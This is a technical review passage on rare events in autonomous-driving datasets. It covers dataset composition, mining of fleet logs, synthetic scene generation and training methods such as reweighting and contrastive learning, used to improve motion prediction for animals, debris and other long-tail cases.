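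The *data card nuScenes* lists 787 boxes for animals, or 0.07% of the total, compared with 208,240 for adult pedestrians. At two labelled frames a second, the animal boxes represent about six and a half minutes in view, summed over all the animals. The class table in *nuScenes* (2020) marks animals and debris as "void" in both the detection and tracking challenges, so a model can ignore every animal in the dataset without lowering its score.

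Children are even scarcer than debris. nuScenes has 2,066 bounding boxes for children, about one for every hundred adult boxes, and its challenges merge children and adults into a single pedestrian class. A predictor that forecasts adults well but running children badly would still get a good combined score.

Missing labels may also make rare events seem scarcer than they are in the recordings. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) notes that dogs and similar objects usually appear in training recordings but are not labeled. Labeling old recordings can recover some of these events if the raw sensor data still exist. The Waymo motion data and the Argoverse 2 forecasting data consist mainly of finished tracks, so outside researchers have no video to search for unlabeled objects.

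### A few cities

Waymo collected its motion data in six US cities, and the Argoverse 2 data comes from Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington. The 1,000 nuScenes scenes, which *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes as carefully selected, come from Boston and Singapore. Deer and moose seldom live in city centers, so they are rarer in these datasets than on a country's roads as a whole. Researchers have recorded deer in Michigan, as a later section describes, but such collections are unusual.

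The frequency of ordinary road users also varies between cities. According to *Argoverse 2*, motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit. Recording more hours in the same place does little to capture this variation. An older dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft contains 1,118 hours of driving, nearly twice as much as Waymo's, but all of it was recorded on 10 km of road.

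### How Waymo mined WOD-E2E

A company with millions of recorded miles has to find the rare events in them. Xu and colleagues explain how they did this for WOD-E2E, the dataset of difficult drives whose human ratings are the basis of the Rater Feedback Score.

They began by defining 11 groups of scenes. Ten have a theme, such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins or special vehicles, and the last holds everything else. For most groups, they wrote rules that run on labels Waymo's software had already generated, including detected objects, tracks, maps and forecasts. The criteria for the cyclist group, for example, cover riders who lose control near the car. The "foreign object debris" group includes animals on the road and anything in the car's path that could damage it, such as a large box or broken glass.

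Rules work badly for objects that nobody thought of in advance. For the "Spotlight" group, Xu and colleagues used Google's language model Gemini to search the database for scenes containing particular unusual objects, according to their supplement. People then reviewed the automatically selected scenes and removed the ordinary ones.

Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on a recent batch of logs. The mileage in the last row is calculated from the 30% that reviewers kept.

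| Stage | Miles left | Share of all miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All logs | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After automatic selection | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After human review | About 2,070 | 0.03% |

The automatic step makes the review practical. At 20 mph, 6.4 million miles would take about 320,000 hours to watch at normal speed, while 6,888 miles take 344 hours. Seven of every ten selected miles were still ordinary, so without the review, the dataset would have been mostly normal driving.

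The 0.03% includes only the difficult events that this procedure found, so their true frequency may be higher. Xu and colleagues report how many finds the reviewers rejected but not how many events the rules missed, and the reviewers saw only the scenes that the rules selected. If the rules missed half of the qualifying miles, the true share would be 0.06%. The misses are unlikely to be random, because a rule based on detected objects cannot find an animal that the software failed to detect. The dataset may therefore contain too few of the events that its maker's perception software handles worst.

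The figure also covers all 11 groups, including familiar situations such as road closures, and animals account for only a small part of it. An event that occurs once per million miles would appear only about six times in the batch.

The released dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, but these segments add up to about 22 hours. The largest groups are intersections, foreign object debris and pedestrians.

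To show that the scenes in WOD-E2E are unusual, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of test scenes from several datasets on a scale from 0 to 100, based on front-camera images and a prompt that described four levels of rarity. The highest-rated tenth of WOD-E2E scenes averaged about 93, and the dataset scored higher than the others at every point of the ranking.

WOD-E2E probably does contain more unusual scenes than the other datasets, since Waymo searched for them and people checked the results. The Gemini scores add little evidence for this. Gemini was prompted to consider complexity and risk as well as rarity, so a busy junction could score high without being rare. It also had no data on how often events happen, so it could only rate how unusual a scene looked. A deer at dusk might score high even though drivers on some country roads meet one every week. Gemini had also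 helped pick some of the scenes, and a model from the same family is likely to score those scenes high. Waymo could measure rarity better by counting how often each kind of event occurs per million miles in its logs.

A bigger drawback of WOD-E2E for someone building a motion predictor is that the release consists only of video from eight cameras, a rough route instruction, and the ego vehicle's own motion. Xu and colleagues list no tracks of other road users, although the raters who scored the driving had such annotations on their screens. A developer who wants a deer's path has to detect and track the deer in the video, without lidar, and any mistakes end up in the training data.

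### KITScenes LongTail, STU and AnoVox

Three smaller datasets show other ways of getting unusual scenes. The table compares them with WOD-E2E.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Labels | Tracks of other objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments of 20 s | Mined from fleet logs | Ego path, scene group, some human ratings | None listed |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 s | Recorded in south-west Germany | Ego path, instructions, alternative paths, written reasoning | None listed |
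| STU | 70 sequences with anomalies | 68 staged, 2 found on public roads | Lidar points of each object | Derivable, but the objects lie still |
| AnoVox | 245,600 frames | CARLA simulator | Outline of each object in 2D and 3D | Derivable, with little unusual motion |

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes KITScenes LongTail, a dataset recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The researchers chose routes with many construction zones and intersections and selected accidents, road closures and bad weather. The dataset totals two and a half hours, split into 500 training, 100 validation and 400 test scenarios.

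Wagner and colleagues found further long-tail scenes for KITScenes LongTail by comparison with nuScenes. They ranked the situations in nuScenes by frequency and counted anything outside the most common 80% as long tail. Night driving qualified because about 88% of nuScenes scenes take place by day. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also qualified, since the top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in an older dataset, but half of each day's driving hours in a German winter are dark, and overtaking on an autobahn is routine. A good score on KITScenes LongTail is therefore weak evidence that a predictor can handle deer or debris, and animals are not among the scenario types they list.

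They also write that WOD-E2E offers only the current camera images, not video, but Xu and colleagues describe video at ten frames a second, lasting 20 seconds in the training segments and 12 in the test segments. Anyone hoping to extract tracks from WOD-E2E should check the files first.

For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues took the opposite approach and placed obstacles by hand on quiet, slow roads. In their team of four, two people watched for traffic from either end, one put objects such as a computer monitor on the road, and the fourth drove past at no more than 50 km/h while a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras recorded. If a vehicle approached, they stopped and cleared the road. Labelling took about six hours per scene. They assigned 19 sequences to validation and 51 to a closed test set.

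Each object keeps the same label throughout a sequence, so a developer can track its position over time, but the objects do not move. The tracks are still useful because a predictor should forecast that a monitor in a lane will stay there, and it might not if it has learned that things in a lane travel along it. They include no moving debris, such as a ladder sliding or a box blowing across the road, which would be much more dangerous to stage. Nekrasov and colleagues also deliberately left out unusual behaviour by drivers.

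AnoVox avoids the danger by using the CARLA simulator. Bogdoll and colleagues added 178 types of object to it, including 33 animals and 53 household items, and generated 20-second scenes in which one of them appears on the car's route. The labels are exact because the simulator records where everything is. But the paper describes placing the animals in the lane and gives them no behaviour of their own. A few trees fall over, and the only unusual behaviour by a road user is in a separate set of scenes, where a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

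None of the four datasets has a large set of motion tracks of real animals, debris and people who appear suddenly, the data most needed for motion prediction. WOD-E2E and KITScenes LongTail are for models that plan the car's own path, while STU and AnoVox test whether a model can pick out an unfamiliar object. Nekrasov and colleagues know of two collections of real lidar data for testing on road anomalies, TOR4D and Rare4D, but both are proprietary.

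### Choices for a collector

*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert et al., 2026), from the Karlsruhe group behind KITScenes, recommends first asking what the missing dataset is holding up. A team may lack the data to train a method, or it may have a method but no trustworthy way to measure it. Training usually requires a large amount of automatically labeled data, while measurement requires a small set that people have carefully chosen and checked. A team that mainly needs to find out whether its predictor handles dogs would therefore gain little from another million miles of fleet driving.

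They also recommend recording new data only if relabelling, combining or simulating data would not be enough. For animals, an easy first step would be to join the dog boxes in the Argoverse 2 sensor dataset into tracks, which the labels already allow. This would yield only minutes of data and very few dogs that bolt, but it would quickly show whether the rest of the pipeline can handle an animal. Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggest producing a small, complete sample like this early on, because it exposes hidden assumptions before they become harder to fix.

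A team that searches its own logs needs trigger rules, which are conditions that mark a stretch of driving for keeping. An obvious rule is to keep any stretch where the car braked hard, which requires no object classes. That rule would have missed the death of KitKat, the San Francisco shop cat, because the Waymo car did not brake for the cat. A rule that compares each object's actual path with a constant-velocity forecast would catch a dog that swerves, even if it were mislabeled, but would miss a mattress lying still. Several crude rules that miss different events are probably better than one refined rule.

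Developers can fill some of the gaps by searching recorded images by description. A developer types "animal near the road at night", and a model that relates text to images returns the closest matches. This works for objects that have no class of their own. It is less effective for finding particular motions, because a single image can show a deer but not that it is about to turn back. The search model can also fail to recognize objects, and an animal that the driving software can barely detect may be just as hard for the search model to find.

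Human reviewers remove false finds, but the cost of review limits how loose the trigger rules can be. It is harder to tell how many events never reached the reviewers. At a rate of 0.03%, events are too rare to count by watching random footage, but two independent searches allow an estimate. Suppose the trigger rules find 60 encounters with animals, the description search finds 50, and 30 of those are the same. The description search has found half of the encounters that the rules found. If it also finds half of all encounters, the total is about 100. The two methods together found 80, so about 20 are still missing. Both methods are likely to miss the same dark animals at night, which would make this estimate too low.

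Finally, dataset builders must decide how to keep test events out of the training data. When several clips come from one drive, a random split may put the same dog in both sets. Separate cars can also record the same event. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix within minutes of each other, and if one recording had gone into training and the other into testing, the test would have measured what the model had memorized. Splitting by place and date prevents this. WOD-E2E partly separates its data by place, since several of its cities appear only in the test set.

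Testing a model on unfamiliar objects requires checking that they are absent from its training data. Nekrasov and colleagues chose objects for STU that did not appear in the labels of existing training sets. They criticize CODA, a collection of unusual objects from existing datasets, because some of its "anomalies", such as traffic cones, may also occur in the training data. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that only a simulator gives full control, since any large set of unlabelled real recordings will contain some anomalies by chance. Pretraining on internet images makes it harder to keep test objects out of the training data of camera-based models, which have almost certainly encountered pictures of deer. Deer are easier to exclude for a predictor that receives only tracks, because few public tracks of deer exist.

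A team may record too few rare events to split them between training and testing. With 30 recordings of deer, it could train on 20 and test on 10, but the result would be too noisy to show whether the training had worked. It would probably do better to train on artificial deer and keep all 30 recordings for testing, because only tests on real deer can show whether the predictor learned anything true about them.

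## Generating rare events artificially

A team that keeps all its deer recordings for testing needs another source of training examples, and one option is to generate them artificially. This is harder for a motion predictor than for a detector. A detector can learn a lot from an artificial deer that looks right, even if it moves unrealistically. A predictor learns from the movement, so it also learns any mistakes in how the generator moves the deer.

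### Who chooses the event and what keeps it realistic

| Method | Who or what chooses the event | What keeps it realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted scene | A programmer | The simulator's physics and the programmer's knowledge |
| Altered recording | An engineer who changes part of a real scene | The unchanged part of the recording |
| Conflict search | An algorithm that looks for dangerous motion | A penalty for implausible motion |
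| Generated trajectories | A user's settings or a predictor's errors | Patterns learned from recorded traffic |
| Generated sensor scenes | A user, through text, a layout or an image | Patterns learned from video |

Scripts, such as those behind Fail2Drive's crossing animals, give exact control and exact labels. But the motion is only as realistic as the programmer's idea of how an animal moves, and even cars are hard to script convincingly. *R3ST* (2025) describes unrealistic vehicle movement as a significant limitation of synthetic datasets and addresses it by putting recorded vehicle paths into an artificial 3D scene. Doing the same for deer would require recorded deer paths, which the team lacks.

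Altering a recording preserves most of the real scene. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a video model that can continue a scene from an edited first image. In one example, they replaced a bus with a truck hauling trees, and the model generated the later frames and the other cameras' views. The user still specifies where the new object goes. If the truck follows the bus's old path, a predictor that works from tracks gets almost the same input as it did for the bus.

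A conflict search changes how another road user moves until it endangers the ego vehicle. In simplified form, it looks for the trajectory $y$ that maximises

$$D(y) + \beta \log p(y)$$

Here $D$ is a danger score, such as closeness to a collision, $p(y)$ is the trajectory's probability under a model of normal traffic, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. If $\beta$ is too small, drivers swerve into the car for no reason, and if it is too large, the search returns ordinary traffic. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that such methods can optimise a proxy for danger and produce implausible scenes, so better results on artificial data may not reduce real risk.

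*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applies the search method STRIVE to 158 nuScenes scenes. For each scene, STRIVE generates one trajectory that brings a vehicle or pedestrian into conflict with the ego vehicle and a "solution" trajectory that avoids the conflict. The solution is useful for training a planner because it shows that the crash was avoidable. But a predictor trained on too many such scenes would predict that ordinary drivers will swerve at the ego vehicle.

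Learned generators can let the user set the level of danger directly. Waabi's *Conditional Flow VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* offers three levels: nominal, safety-critical and very safety-critical. Software labeled the training scenes with these levels based on the vehicles' motion and the time left before a collision. The training data mixed real and simulated scenes, so some of the dangerous driving the generator learned to imitate was probably simulated.

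### GALTraj, step by step

Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, let the predictor's own errors decide which events to generate. Their method, GALTraj, works as a loop:

1. Train the predictor normally for two-thirds of the usual number of passes through the data.
2. Find every road user whose minADE, with six guesses, exceeds a threshold. Training already calculates this error, so the search costs almost nothing.
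3. Generate new versions of the scenes that contain these road users.
4. Add the new scenes to the training data, and sample the older data less often.
5. Train further, then search the original recordings for failures again.

The third step uses a diffusion model. In training, the developer adds random noise to recorded trajectories in $K$ small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to undo each step. To generate traffic, the developer starts from pure noise and runs the network $K$ times. Most of the training data is ordinary traffic, so the generated traffic is usually ordinary too and would seldom include a U-turn.

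Guidance means steering this process towards a wanted result, and GALTraj does so in two ways. "Real guidance" starts from the recorded future with some noise added, instead of from pure noise. For example, if the predictor failed on a car making a U-turn in front of an oncoming van, Park and colleagues add only a quarter of the noise steps to the car's recorded future, so the model can vary the turn but is unlikely to replace it. The van interacts strongly with that car, so it gets 60% of the steps. The other traffic, which passed normally, starts from pure noise and can end up moving quite differently.

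The second kind, gradient guidance, keeps that new traffic within the rules. At each step $k$, the model proposes a slightly cleaner trajectory with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. GALTraj shifts the mean in the direction that raises a score $C$, which is higher when vehicles stay on the road and keep apart:

$$y_{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \Sigma\,\nabla C(\mu),\; \Sigma\big)$$

Park and colleagues apply this only to the road users that started from pure noise, since the others stay close to real events.

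Each generated scene keeps the recorded past and changes only the future, so the predictor would get the same input repeatedly with different correct answers. To avoid this, Park and colleagues move the time window forward by a random amount, which turns part of the generated future into the past that the predictor receives.

Fewer than 5% of the training samples counted as failures at any point, and the loop added less than 36% to the time for each training pass. It does not slow forecasts in the car.

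### What GALTraj gained

Park and colleagues tested two established predictors, QCNet and MTR. In the table, the hardest 1% are the samples on which an already trained predictor had the highest minADE. The last column gives minFDE for all road users.

| Dataset and predictor | Hardest 1% (m) | All road users (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, QCNet | 4.81 → 3.43 (−29%) | 0.654 → 0.558 (−15%) |
| Argoverse 2, QCNet | 4.47 → 3.76 (−16%) | 0.545 → 0.524 (−4%) |
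| Waymo, MTR | 7.71 → 5.87 (−24%) | 0.806 → 0.773 (−4%) |

Almost any retrained model would do somewhat better on samples chosen because another model failed on them, but GALTraj also beat the alternatives on those samples. For QCNet on the Waymo data, the error was 4.30 m with hard scenes sampled more often and 4.12 m with contrastive training (the next section covers both methods). With GALTraj, the error that only one forecast in a thousand exceeds, which does not depend on a preselected set, also fell from 8.42 to 6.05 m.

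Park and colleagues also report better accuracy on ordinary samples, but their figures clearly support this in only one of the three cases. The last column includes the hardest 1%, whose errors are large enough to affect the average. If the final error on those samples fell by twice as much as their average error, this alone would lower MTR's overall figure by $0.01 \times 2 \times 1.84 = 0.037$ m, more than the whole improvement of 0.033 m. On Argoverse 2, it would explain about two-thirds of the gain. Only QCNet on the Waymo data improved by much more than its hardest samples can account for.

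Guidance made a large difference. Adding unguided scenes reduced QCNet's error on the hardest 1% of the Waymo data only from 4.81 to 4.56 m. When Park and colleagues removed real guidance from the full method, the one-in-a-thousand error rose from 6.05 to 7.56 m. Removing the traffic rules instead raised it to 6.52 m, but increased the overall error more than removing real guidance did, from 0.558 to 0.601 m.

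Some of what the predictor learned did not carry over to new scenes. Its error on the hardest 1% fell by 69% on scenes it had trained on, but by 29% on new ones.

GALTraj found failures mostly in U-turns, other rare manoeuvres and complicated road layouts. It needs a recorded example of a failure before it can generate similar ones, so it cannot generate the track of a bolting deer if the dataset contains no deer tracks.

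### World models that generate sensor data

A driving world model predicts how a scene will develop given the car's actions, often as video. A model trained on more than one fleet's recordings may be able to generate events that a single fleet has rarely encountered.

The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026), announced in February, adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate matching camera and lidar data. Published examples include an elephant, a Texas longhorn, a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed and a vehicle with furniture balanced on top. Engineers can control the ego vehicle's actions, arrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large collection of general videos, which presumably include many animals.

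These examples show that Waymo can generate the scenes, but Waymo did not publish measurements of how closely the elephant's movement matches a real elephant's, or how much better its cars drive after training on such scenes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company uses closed-loop simulation to find rare problems and to train by reinforcement learning, and mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. It does not compare driving with and without generated events.

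One of the February examples shows a flooded cul-de-sac. In May, after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems that might do the same on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). The recall shows that a company's cars can handle a hazard badly even when the company can simulate a similar one. It is weak evidence about the simulator's quality, because a cul-de-sac is not a fast road and it is unknown whether Waymo had trained on simulated floods.

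The British company Wayve says that, in early studies, simulated tests with its GAIA-3 model closely matched real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Agreement on ordinary drives would not show that the model simulates animal movement correctly.

Cheng and colleagues found that generated clips improved perception. In hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, they found fewer than five clips of trucks hauling large trees. The branches hide almost the whole truck from behind, and a detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0% of the labelled examples. They adapted their generator to the few real clips, generated 500 more and retrained the detector, which then found 69.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary objects did not change. However, the test contained only 99 labelled boxes, and at ten frames a second a single truck produces that many in ten seconds. The test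 may therefore cover very few trucks, possibly the same ones the generator learned from.

*OpenLongTail* comes closer to measuring whether driving improves, although only in simulation. It starts with real front-camera videos of rare events and generates the missing side views. Fine-tuning the driving model Alpamayo R1 on the combined views raised its closed-loop score in AlpaSim from 0.534 to 0.748. Fine-tuning on real footage from all the cameras gave 0.764, so the generated views were nearly as useful as real ones.

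However, most of the improvement apparently came from further training on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories. Even without the generated rare events, this training raised the score to 0.716 and cut the collision rate from 58.8% to 11.1%. Adding the generated events reduced the collision rate to zero.

### The realism objection

The main objection to all learned generators is that they can only reproduce motion resembling their training data. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), video models tend to mimic the closest training example when given a new task. For a deer at the roadside, the closest example might be a pedestrian or a dog on a lead. A predictor trained on the generated video could then learn that deer cross at walking pace, even if the images looked perfect.

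The Wisconsin study provides direct evidence that this happens with crashes, which are also nearly absent from driving datasets. Two earlier world models, Vista and GEM, received one image from each of 100 real dashcam crashes and the path the recording car took. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the others, the models often stopped the car, froze the scene or made the other vehicle vanish.

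Video models can also miss the physical detail that decides what happens next. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. In one pair, the first image shows a box just far enough onto a table to stay there, and the second shows it slightly further out, so that it will fall. A model solves a pair only if the videos it generates from both images end correctly. The best model solved 18.3% of pairs, while random guessing would solve 25%. A model can score below chance because it fails every pair in which it gives both images the same ending.

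When the prompt stated the outcome, the best model solved 73.7% of the pairs. Video models can therefore often render motion that they cannot predict, which suggests using a separate system to determine the motion. In *TeraSim-World* (2025), a traffic simulator computes the vehicles' movements, and a video model then generates what the cameras would record.

A physics engine could simulate how debris moves. The developer does not know every object's friction coefficient but can draw a new value for each scene. For a ladder that slides off a truck at 20 m/s, coefficients from 0.8 down to 0.3 give stopping distances from 25 to 68 m, so the predictor would learn a realistic range instead of a single distance. Tumbling is harder to simulate because each bounce depends on the object's exact shape and how it lands.

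Physics is much less useful for simulating a deer's movement. It limits how sharply the animal can turn or accelerate, which rules out some impossible tracks, but it does not determine whether the deer bolts, freezes or turns back.

Video models may also be able to learn more physics than the table-edge results suggest. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (2026) describes a video model that learned a nonlinear law of a swinging object's motion from ordinary video training but could not produce the swing from a single image. A generator may therefore do better when it starts from several frames of a moving deer than from a still picture.

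Training on recorded examples is the more promising approach for animals. The Wisconsin team trained its own model on 6,194 clips of real crashes as well as routine driving. It generated the collision in 86% of the crash scenes and a false collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection. The 86% may somewhat overstate the model's ability, because the recorded path continues through the crash and any sudden jolt in it could reveal the outcome.

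A second test avoids that problem. The team drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart, which in some trials came out from behind a parked car, and kept the recordings out of the training data. At 30 moments after the dummy had started to cross, the team used each world model to choose between braking and driving on. The crash-trained model favoured braking every time, and Vista did so 30% of the time. At 30 earlier moments, the crash-trained model led to unnecessary braking three times and Vista never did. The models only rated options on recorded data and did not control the van, but this is good evidence that real examples of rare events can correct a generator.

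Dashcam videos could provide such examples for deer. Waymo's world model can convert ordinary video into a simulation with camera and lidar data, and the company considers these simulations its most realistic.

Even real examples provide limited variety, because 1,000 variants of five recorded deer still contain the decisions of only five deer. GALTraj's noise setting controls how much each variant differs from the recording. With little noise, the variant is almost a copy, but as the noise rises, a diffusion model trained on traffic increasingly replaces the deer's motion with that of a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.

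Testing therefore requires real deer that neither the predictor nor the generator has encountered, even as a seed. A fair test would compare a predictor trained on generated deer with a constant-velocity baseline and with a predictor given the same amount of extra ordinary driving, since *OpenLongTail* shows how much ordinary data can achieve alone. If the first predictor cannot beat both on real deer, it has probably learned nothing useful about deer from the generated motion. None of these generators appears to have passed such a test for the motion of animals or debris.

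## Training a predictor so that rare cases count

Training normally minimises a predictor's average error, so rare examples, whether recorded or generated, may have little effect on what it learns. Researchers have developed training methods that give these examples more influence. In published tests, these methods often cut the largest errors by a sixth to a third. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the rare cases for each test, which makes some of the newest results hard to interpret.

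### Three ways to decide what is rare

A training method can favour samples that occur seldom, samples that a simple baseline forecasts badly, or samples in which the motion is risky or abrupt. These rules can pick entirely different scenes. Suppose a car meets three road users on one drive:

| Road user | How common | Straight-line error after 3 s | Inverse time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
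| Horse-drawn carriage moving steadily on an empty street | Very rare | About 0 m | 0 |
| Car turning left at a junction | Common | 18 m | 0 |
| Oncoming car in its own lane, 10 m away | Common | About 0 m | 2.7 per second |

Of the three road users, only the carriage is rare, and its motion is easy to forecast. The turning car drives at 8 m/s around a curve with a 15 m radius, so a straight-line forecast is far off, even though left turns are common. The oncoming car is just as ordinary and stands out only because of how researchers calculate risk.

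Inverse time to collision is one divided by the number of seconds until two road users would meet, so a higher value means more danger. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, calculate it from the relative position $r$ and relative velocity $v$ of the two road users, and count negative values as zero:

$$\frac{\max(0,\, -r\cdot v)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The formula measures how fast the two are approaching each other but not whether their paths cross. If two cars drive towards each other at 15 m/s each in lanes 3.5 m apart, the result 10 m before they pass is $10 \times 30 / (10^2 + 3.5^2) = 2.7$ per second, as if they would collide in 0.4 seconds.

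The definitions also disagree on real data. Rao and colleagues ranked samples from nuScenes by error (the final error of an established predictor, Trajectron++), by risk (inverse time to collision), and by abruptness (the highest jerk combined with the fastest turning rate). They measured the overlap between the top 5% of each pair of rankings as the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 4.8% between error and abruptness, 5.7% between risk and abruptness, and 1.4% between error and risk. Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by about 2.6%, so the samples with the highest calculated risk were, if anything, less likely than others to be hard to forecast. Ordinary oncoming traffic may partly explain this.

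Frequency is also hard to use in practice, because researchers can't count carriages in a dataset that doesn't label them. Most training methods therefore use a model's forecasting error as a stand-in for rarity.

### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest remedies are to show rare samples to the model more often (resampling) or to multiply their errors by a weight (reweighting). If 100 of 10,000 samples are rare, giving each a weight of 99 makes their total weight equal to that of the other 9,900. But the model still has only 100 rare samples to learn from, and it may memorise them.

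Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues tested both remedies in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021). They rated each sample's difficulty by the error of a Kalman filter, the straight-line method that LongComp also uses. The table shows final errors for two nuScenes tasks, forecasting a vehicle's position on the ground and where a road user will appear in the camera image. Errors in the image are not in metres. The last row shows their own method, which the next part explains.

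| Training | Ground, all (m) | Ground, hardest 1% (m) | Image, all | Image, hardest 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.32 | 1.02 | 7.10 | 36.16 |
| Resampling | 0.37 | 1.33 | 10.20 | 21.62 |
| Reweighting | 0.60 | 1.71 | 16.54 | 15.46 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.30 | 0.85 | 7.04 | 27.49 |

On the ground task, resampling and reweighting made predictions worse even on the hard samples. On the image task, reweighting more than halved the error on the hard samples but more than doubled the average error, which would be hard to accept in a self-driving car.

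Reweighting can also distort a predictor's probabilities. Suppose again that one in 1,000 people standing at a kerb steps out in front of the car. If training multiplies the weight of those cases by $w$, a model that would have learned the true probability $p$ learns

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

If a pedestrian has a 0.1% chance of stepping out ($p = 0.001$) and training gives those cases 100 times the weight of others ($w = 100$), the model predicts a 9% chance, and the planner may brake for many people who don't step out. Weighting examples by the error of a straight-line prediction has this effect, because a person standing still gets a large weight only if they later move.

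### Contrastive learning

Makansi and colleagues also examined why standard training neglects hard cases. A network turns each sample into a feature vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and later layers produce the forecast from it. The vectors of hard samples were scattered among those of easy ones. For example, one pedestrian was walking in a group that followed another group, but had a vector close to those of people in simpler situations. The model's forecast for this pedestrian resembled its forecasts for those people and was badly wrong.

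Their remedy, contrastive learning, adds a second training goal that moves the vectors of hard samples closer together, so that the model can learn the cues they share. In slightly simplified form, the loss for sample $i$ is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in P_i\cup N_i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

- $z_i$ is the feature vector of sample $i$, and the dot product $z_i\cdot z_j$ is larger when two vectors are more alike.
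- $P_i$ is the set of positives, the other samples in the training batch whose Kalman error differs from that of $i$ by less than a threshold $\theta_p$. $|P_i|$ is their number.
- $N_i$ is the set of negatives, whose Kalman error differs by more than a second threshold $\theta_n$. Samples between the thresholds belong to neither set.
- $\tau$ is the temperature. A lower value makes the loss concentrate on the negatives most similar to $i$.

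Take a hard sample with one hard positive and two easy negatives, and let $\tau = 0.5$. At first its dot product is 0.2 with the positive and 0.8 and 0.6 with the negatives. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4}+e^{1.6}+e^{1.2}} = -\log\frac{1.49}{9.77} = 1.88$$

If training raises the first value to 0.8 and lowers the others to 0.3 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.48. The hard sample then lies near the other hard sample instead of among the easy ones.

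This loss contains no information about where anyone went, so on its own it would map all the hard samples to one point and erase the information the model needs to make a forecast. Makansi and colleagues therefore added it to the ordinary forecasting loss with a weight $\lambda$. The final error on the hardest 1% fell by 17% for nuScenes vehicles and 18% for the pedestrians of ETH/UCY, a standard collection of filmed walkways, without raising the average error. With $\lambda = 50$, the error on the hardest pedestrians fell from 0.87 to 0.71 m, but with $\lambda = 100$ it rose to 0.97 m, worse than with no contrastive loss.

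Grouping samples by difficulty is also crude. A car that brakes hard and a car that turns sharply can both end up 10 m from a straight-line forecast, so the loss pulls their representations together even though the two maneuvers have little in common.

In *TrACT*, Zhang, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2024) trained a predictor once, recorded its error on each sample after every pass through the data, and sorted the samples into four groups by their final error and how much it had varied during training. On nuScenes, about 66% of samples were easy from the start, and the model learned another 20% over time. Errors stayed large and fluctuated for 11%, and stayed large with little change for 4%. They then averaged the feature vectors in each group and retrained the model with a loss that pulls each sample's feature vector towards its group's average.

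They tested the method on the samples that the baseline, a version of Trajectron++, had predicted worst. The baseline's final error on the worst 1% was 4.43 m. Makansi and colleagues' loss reduced it to 3.09 m and TrACT reduced it to 2.65 m, while the average error over all samples stayed between 0.30 and 0.32 m.

Zhang and colleagues achieved three-quarters of TrACT's improvement with a much simpler change. They retrained the baseline after removing about a fifth of the data, all of it easy. The error on the worst 1% fell to 3.10 m, and the average error stayed the same. However, the typical probability density that the model placed on road users' true future positions fell by about 27% over all samples. Anyone proposing a more elaborate method should first compare it with leaving out some easy data.

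### AMD and decoupled contrastive learning

SAIL comes from a group at the University of Macau that had already published two other methods for rare cases. The earliest, *AMD* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), combines two contrastive losses. For the first, which needs no difficulty scores, AMD makes an altered copy of each track by simplifying it, shifting it, deleting some points or keeping only one stretch. The network learns to give the copy and the original similar vectors, and to separate them from the most similar vectors of other tracks.

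The second loss needs groups, so AMD sorts the feature vectors into clusters and repeats the sorting at intervals, because the vectors change as the network learns. Cluster size then causes a problem. Suppose a sample shares its cluster with $n$ others. An ordinary loss pulls the sample towards its own altered copy and towards each of the $n$ others with equal strength, so the copy accounts for $1/(n+1)$ of the pull. That is half in a cluster of two but only 1% in a cluster of 100. Decoupled contrastive learning corrects this with the weights

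$$w_{\text{copy}} = \alpha(n+1), \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{(1-\alpha)(n+1)}{n}$$

After averaging over all $n+1$ positives, the copy always has a share of $\alpha$, and the other $n$ share the remaining $1-\alpha$. The balance between learning the individual track and learning what the group has in common is therefore the same for common and rare patterns.

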